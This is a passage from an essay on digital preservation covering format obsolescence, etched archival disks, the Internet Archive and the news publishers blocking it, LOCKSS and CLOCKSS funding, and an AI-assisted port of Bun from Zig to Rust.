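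Better measurements of file formats exist. *Formats over Time* (Jackson, 2012) examined more than 2.5 billion files that the Internet Archive had collected from the UK web between 1996 and 2010. Jackson ran two programs that identify a file's format from its contents, because the labels web servers supply are often wrong. One failed to identify about 1% of the files and the other about 10%. For each format, he then counted the years between its first and last appearance in the collection.

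Jackson found that 47 formats had lasted 15 years, the whole length of the collection. Since 1997 about six new formats had appeared each year and about two had disappeared. All six versions of HTML, the language of web pages, were still in use in 2010. He found some formats in decline, such as the early image format XBM, but concluded that most formats last much longer than five years.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a five-year half-life for formats. Fifteen years is three half-lives, so only one format in eight would survive. For 47 to remain, the collection would have had to start with about 376 and lose about 330, whereas Jackson's count, at two a year, comes to fewer than 30.

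Jackson's method measures whether files in a format still turn up on the web, not whether anyone can open them, so it would count an unreadable file on an abandoned page as a sign that its format had survived. He found that formats that had lasted longer were far more common, and took this as evidence that popularity protects a format. Part of that pattern could arise by chance, since a crawler is more likely to catch a common format in both its first year and its last. His results are strong evidence against the idea that formats vanish every few years, but Brand's figure was for data, which can be lost even when their format stays in use.

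### Whether formats still become obsolete

David Rosenthal's objection centres on that distinction. He and Vicky Reich, who founded the LOCKSS programme for preserving academic journals, looked back on the dispute in their *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025). Rosenthal repeated his argument that the web had ended the rapid turnover of formats. He added that Rothenberg had worried about how anyone would interpret the bits and had essentially assumed they would survive.

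Rosenthal dates the change to May 1995, when Stanford's HighWire Press put the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* on the web. From then on, he argues, important information increasingly appeared in formats such as HTML and PDF, open standards that many programs implement. Nobody can change such a standard abruptly without cutting off everyone who still uses the old version. The formats therefore evolve at what he calls "a glacial pace", and the main danger becomes losing the bits themselves, on a scale that grows with the web.

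Other archivists told the LOCKSS team for years that a system without defences against format obsolescence was not real digital preservation. The team then built a defence that it was sure nobody would ever need. *Transparent Format Migration of Preserved Web Content* explains the method. A browser tells a server which formats it accepts, so if a future browser no longer accepted an old image format, the archive could convert the image when the browser requested it.

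Rosenthal's argument is persuasive for ordinary web pages, though there are exceptions. The major browsers stopped running Flash, Adobe's format for animations and games, around the end of 2020, but this fits his explanation because a single company controlled the format.

His argument is less reassuring about records that were never on the web. He accepts that a fixed stock of older documents remains and expects emulation to handle it, but adds that "almost no-one cared" about information outside the web. Low demand might keep an archive from spending money on such records, but historians may still want them later. Doig describes two tapes whose label suggested that they contained Landsat images of Vietnam. In the early 2000s a company copied the bits off the tapes but could make no sense of the files. The archive kept the files anyway and returned to the problem in 2020. The bits were safe,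 but interpreting them was difficult, as Rothenberg had predicted.

### Records that have to run

Like Lanier on the forum, Brand separated passive records, such as emails and photographs, from active ones, which somebody has to run, perhaps on experimental equipment that exists in a single laboratory. His examples of active records were a virtual-reality model of Berlin that planners had used for years and the US Army's computer model of a decisive tank battle in the Gulf War. He wrote that both would "almost certainly be lost". He was making predictions about working systems, so these examples are separate from the losses he said had already happened.

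Preserving such a model is also less clearly defined than preserving a photograph. An archive might keep the map data behind the Berlin model, or the recorded movements of the tanks, and still be unable to let anyone walk through the city or replay the battle. Emulation can help if the original ran on a common computer, but it also has to reproduce special displays and controls.

The web has made active records common. Rosenthal points out in the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* that even the first American website, which opened in December 1991, searched databases, so the same link could return different results as the data changed. Clifford Lynch, a specialist in networked information, warned in 2001 that a site could tailor what it showed to each recipient. An archivist then has to decide whose version to keep, and there may be no version that counts as the original.

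Programs that rely on other programs across a network are even harder to preserve. In a 2013 passage quoted in Overland, Rosenthal argued that a perfect emulator is not enough if the services a program calls have closed or now return different results. Those services depend on other services in turn. The writer Giovanni Tiso concluded that complete preservation would mean storing the network itself as it ran, which he considered technically impossible. Rosenthal's confidence in web formats thus does not extend to everything people do on the web, since a browser may open a saved page from a social network correctly but show almost nothing of what its users saw.

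### The charge of alarmism

Tiso made this point in the 2015 *Overland* article that accused Vint Cerf of alarmism. Cerf had warned of "a forgotten generation, or even a forgotten century", and Tiso replied that nobody could put the problem in more apocalyptic terms. He noted that common formats for text, pictures and video were fairly open and stable, and that most people could look after their own files by copying them. He thought the danger was greater for national libraries, which try to preserve a whole culture.

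The charge fits Brand's language too. He called data irretrievable before their custodians had tried very hard to retrieve them, and in MIT's case while a rescue was already under way. The foundation went further in its 2007 post, stating as fact that the present would "be known as the digital dark age".

Tiso still saw a risk of loss. In a comment below his article, he described finding undeveloped film of his parents' 1961 wedding hidden in a piece of furniture and getting perfect pictures from it. He doubted that anyone could find forgotten digital pictures in the same way. The 1973 Unix tape suggests that it can happen, but reading that tape required specialists with a modified tape drive and custom software. A family with a box of old disks would need to know that such people exist and think the contents worth their time.

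## The remedies: etched disks, constant copying and programs that keep files in use

Specialists like those who read the 1973 Unix tape start work after a record has gone missing. Brand wanted an arrangement in which somebody would always have an intact version to go back to. In *Written on the Wind* he called this a two-path strategy and considered it the most reliable remedy.

An archivist first records the current version of a digital work on a medium that lasts for centuries. Brand suggested silicon disks etched by Norsam, a company in New Mexico. Meanwhile people go on using the ordinary copy, migrate it whenever machines or formats change, and periodically etch the latest version. If the ordinary copy becomes unusable because nobody has maintained it, a later reader goes back to the last etching and resumes the process from there. With an etching every twenty years, they would lose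 at most twenty years of changes. An earlier, more modest version of the idea, from the Getty meeting, was a library of 10,000 books that someone would recopy every ten years, with an etched copy beside it.

Copying and etching each make up for a weakness in the other. Copying keeps a work usable, but Brand knew from the history of manuscripts that copyists make mistakes and add "improvements" of their own. An etched text cannot change in this way, though it becomes less familiar to readers every year.

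Brand says little about how a reader would restart the chain. As Rothenberg had pointed out, etched data still need the right program to be readable. In his post to the meeting's forum, Lanier guessed that people could usually revive an interactive work after about three generations of hardware and software, while plainer documents in popular formats might survive dozens or even hundreds. By that estimate, someone would have to revive an etched video game within a few decades.

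### The Rosetta Disk

According to the Rosetta Project's *Very Long-Term Backup*, Norsam promised to etch 350,000 pages onto a three-inch nickel disk with a life of 2,000 to 10,000 years. The Long Now Foundation decided to fill one with a record of human languages, built around the book of Genesis because so many people had already translated it. The foundation expected the work to take a year, but it took eight. In 2000, Norsam's equipment could not handle such a large collection, and nobody had gathered the translations in one place.

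The disk that the foundation unveiled in 2008 holds about 13,500 pages in some 1,500 languages. The pages include the first three chapters of Genesis, standard word lists and pronunciation guides. They are stored as tiny pictures rather than digital data, so a reader needs a 750-power microscope but no program. On the other side, a message in eight major languages spirals inwards and shrinks until it is too small to read with the naked eye, so someone who found the disk without a manual could still guess that there was more to magnify.

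The foundation settled for 13,500 pages, less than 4% of the promised 350,000. Optics probably explains much of the gap. If 13,500 pages filled one face of a three-inch disk, each would be about half a millimetre wide, and ordinary print reduced to that size can still be read with an optical microscope. At 350,000 pages, each would be about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and the letters' strokes would be thinner than a five-thousandth of a millimetre, roughly the finest detail an optical microscope can show. Readers would need an electron microscope, and the disk would lose the simplicity that was its main attraction.

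Price was the other obstacle. The Long Now Foundation's *THE ROSETTA DISK*, written when only one disk existed, proposed spreading tens of thousands of copies of the disk around the world. In 2008 the foundation had five hand-made prototypes and charged $25,000 for each. At that price, ten thousand disks would cost $250 million.

The Rosetta Project calls the disk the "physical companion" to an online language archive. By 2008 the project had gathered material in 2,300 languages, and the collection had already outgrown the disk. An earlier disk with 6,000 pages had left Earth in 2004 on the European Space Agency's Rosetta probe, which ended its mission on a comet in 2016. Etching two disks, four years apart, from a growing collection is fairly close to what Brand had in mind. But both disks preserve scanned pages, which are the easiest kind of record to etch.

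### Glass, DNA and the price of permanence

Engineers have since worked on media that would hold far more. In the Gizmodo article *Will We Ever Solve the Problem of Losing Data?*, Lee (2026) mentions that Microsoft is still investing in glass storage, which the company hopes will last 10,000 years. Rosenthal was scathing about such hopes in the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*. In April 2025 he thought that neither silica glass nor DNA storage was within five years of the market, although research on glass had begun fifteen years earlier and on DNA thirty-six years earlier. The only complete DNA drive he knew of had cost about $10,000 and taken 21 hours to write and read back five bytes.

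His main complaint, more than delay, was that a large archive would replace a disc within years even if it could last for millennia. Most of the cost of such an archive is in the machinery, buildings and staff around the medium. Because newer media hold more data in the same space, the owner saves money by moving everything to them long before the old media wear out.

This is a good argument about data centres, but it only partly answers Brand. He wanted an etching to survive a period when nobody was paying for a data centre, so a disc that needs no attention is worth having even if it is a poor investment. Rosenthal's other objection applies to Brand as well. A single copy on any medium can be lost to fire, flood or deliberate destruction, so an archive needs several copies, which adds to the expense.

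Jack Cushman, who directs the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School, told Lee that even several copies may not be enough, because a single event can destroy them all if one administrator, government or source of money controls them. He wants copies with different vulnerabilities, and libraries that repair the damaged ones. Brand's two paths do quite well by this standard, because a nickel disk and a file on a server are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

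### The Internet Archive and its publishers

In 2001 the Long Now Foundation also started Long Server, a set of mirrored and regularly updated machines for long-term collections, and it later worked on software for converting old file formats. The foundation's director, Alexander Rose, told Communications of the ACM that the main aim was to make people aware that their data would not last.

Kahle did the same on a far larger scale. The Internet Archive held about 4 terabytes in 1998 and more than 2 petabytes by 2011, so it doubled roughly every seventeen months. By March 2024 its Wayback Machine contained 866 billion web pages on about 20,000 hard drives. Rosenthal expected it to reach a trillion pages in 2026.

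The Archive's staff must constantly replace drives to preserve this collection. In 2015 they replaced 2,453, or 6.7 a day, many because they showed early signs of failure. In 2016 the average drive had been running for 779 days and the oldest for 6.85 years. The average was low partly because the Archive kept adding new drives, but very few can have been far into the 5 to 10 years that Brand gave magnetic disks. If the staff stopped this large-scale refreshing, much of the collection would be gone within a decade.

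Some news publishers have recently blocked or limited the Archive's access to their articles, a problem that more copying cannot solve. By January 2026, according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), they included the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and many papers owned by Gannett. The publishers feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. Robert Hahn, who handles the *Guardian*'s licensing, had no complaint about the Archive itself and spoke of "the law of unintended consequences".

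The restrictions spread quickly. In April, WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that 23 major news sites and the discussion site Reddit were blocking the Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* cited a later Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local news sites in the United States, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* found that European media were blocking the Archive too. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied in a Techdirt article titled *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). Outside news, Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, describes similar pressure from generative AI on free encyclopedias, software directories and open scientific repositories.

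These restrictions differ in how much they harm later historians. The *Guardian* still admits the crawler but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, so a copy may survive for readers after the dispute ends. If a site blocks the crawler, the Archive gets no copy. The site's owner presumably keeps one but may have no business reason to maintain it. Local papers' archives are probably most at risk, since many papers have already lost most of their reporters and some will close.

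### Programs as readers

In the 1990s, Lanier proposed preserving the world's digital records by keeping them in "artificial perpetual use". He thought the Torah had lasted because people read and copied it constantly, not only when they needed to. Autonomous programs could do the same for every file, including those that no human had looked at for five hundred years.

Whenever a machine or an operating system changed, the programs would run the old works and check that they still behaved correctly. If a work failed, engineers could adjust the new system to suit it. Lanier gave the example of Apple, which tested many existing applications against each change to the Macintosh. If the system was not adjusted, someone would have to alter the work, which he admitted would damage its authenticity as a record. He hoped computers might eventually do some of these repairs themselves.

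Lanier contrasted this with the view of Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology. By Lanier's account, Drexler believed that fast computers and intelligent algorithms would one day untangle old formats and software, so archivists could store everything and wait. Lanier doubted it, because the mass of old material would grow ever faster and because there are theoretical limits on how good such algorithms can become. He did not name the limits, but one well-known result is that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike, so no machine could certify every translation of old software. Experience also discouraged him, because people had tried to move virtual worlds, including one for planning brain surgery, out of the discontinued software of his old company, VPL, and had found it impossible.

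Brand relayed Lanier's proposal because he expected digital works to outnumber their possible human users. He added that "even robot users might break continuity", without explaining how. Continuity might break if somebody stopped paying for the programs, or if the programs changed a file slightly at every conversion until little of the original remained, and the etched copy protects against both.

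AI agents can now do much of the repair work that Lanier hoped for. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was using his employer's product.)

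Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working on rules for translating one language into the other. After a trial on three files, he set up to 64 agents to work on all 1,448. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. None of the translated code worked at first. Later rounds fixed the compilation errors, then the failures in Bun's own tests. By July, Willison (2026) had found traces of the Rust version inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

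The tests made this feasible. Bun's developers had written about a million checks in TypeScript, a separate language, so the checks they had run on the Zig version could also be run on the Rust one. Sumner also had the complete source code, a working original to compare with the new version, and years of experience writing Bun.

An archivist with a forgotten program may have none of these. The best check for the team that restored ELIZA was a conversation printed in 1966. A more capable AI would make better guesses faster, but if two reconstructions both fit everything that survives, no AI, however capable, could tell which one matches the original.

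Sumner's port therefore supports Lanier's scheme better than Drexler's. Lanier's programs would check a work at every change, much as Bun's tests checked Bun, while Drexler's plan leaves the work untouched until nothing remains that could confirm a translation. Drexler was probably right about simpler records such as a WordStar letter, where a reader can easily see whether the recovered text makes sense.

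The port also illustrates Lanier's worry about authenticity. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects a class of memory errors that had been a recurring problem in Bun. The change helps his users, but a historian of software may want the original version, which had those errors.

### Who pays

Brand's claim that archives have no business case fits the early history of LOCKSS fairly well. Each LOCKSS library runs a cheap computer that collects the journals the library subscribes to. The computers compare their copies and vote on which is correct, and a computer that loses the vote repairs its copy from another library's. When Reich and Rosenthal first proposed this at Stanford, Michael Keller, the university's librarian, told them not to cost him any money. Michael Lesk, whose storage estimates Brand had cited, and Donald Waters of the Mellon Foundation arranged grants that kept the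 programme going until libraries could pay for support.

In the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, Reich called it "a hard sell" because librarians spend scarce money on their current readers. LOCKSS survived by keeping its staff small, its salaries low and some money in reserve.

Publishers have been more willing to pay for preservation than Brand's argument would suggest. In 2006 several of them proposed CLOCKSS, a joint archive with libraries. It opened fully in 2008 and keeps identical copies in eleven libraries around the world. Publishers now provide 70% of its income and libraries 30%, and the gap is widening. The arrangement probably suits publishers because CLOCKSS releases a journal only when it is no longer available elsewhere, so it does not compete with subscriptions. It also reassures libraries that they will not lose access to what they pay for.

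*Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal founded in 1973, stopped publishing in 2023 and disappeared from its publisher's website, so even current subscribers lost access to fifty years of articles. The CLOCKSS archive had all 106 volumes, and in June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford put them online for anyone to read. Preserving records this way makes business sense when buyers care about permanence and sellers can share the cost. Private letters have no such buyers or sellers, and local newspapers may not either.

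Money alone does not protect records, because some owners remove them on purpose. Reich reported that thousands of American government web pages and datasets had gone offline after the change of administration in 2025, and she called attack from inside an institution the greatest threat to digital preservation. Brand had blamed haste and neglect in his essays. Officials who wanted to withdraw a paper document had to ask more than a thousand libraries to return it, but they can delete a web page without telling anyone. Volunteers and libraries copy government sites at the end of each presidency, but Stanford and North Texas are the only universities that are partners in the effort.

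With unlimited funds to preserve digital information for a century, Trevor Owens of the American Institute of Physics would spend the money on institutions. When the Harvard Library Innovation Lab asked him how he would approach the task, he answered that the technical problems were largely solved and that a repository consists of people, their roles and the funding for them.

### Brand on maintenance

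Brand has since turned to writing about maintenance. The first part of his book *Maintenance: Of Everything* came out in 2026, and the second is due in 2027, according to his website. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he argued that software is harder to maintain than hardware because it "keeps moving". He also said that skilled maintainers come to know more about a system than its designers do, and that things go well when the designers listen to them. In 1999 he had wanted a similar relationship between engineers and archivists.

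Brand is mostly hopeful about AI. He told EconTalk (2026) that it would relieve programmers of much of the tedious work of keeping software running, though people would spend more of their lives "arguing with robots" that had misjudged what they wanted. He listed keeping links alive among the tasks of software maintenance, which was the closest he came to the concerns of his old essays. He did not mention archives or a digital dark age.

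Brand asked Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of very large construction projects, about the upkeep of infrastructure, and Flyvbjerg replied that he could tell him nothing. Owners' accounts combine the cost of maintaining a structure with the cost of operating it, so nobody can study maintenance separately. Archivists would recognise the difficulty. A library that cannot say what preservation costs will also find it hard to request the money.

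Brand admitted in the same interview that he was "a terrible maintainer". But he has put his archive of more than 40,000 photographs online and given up his copyright in them, so anyone can keep a copy without asking him.
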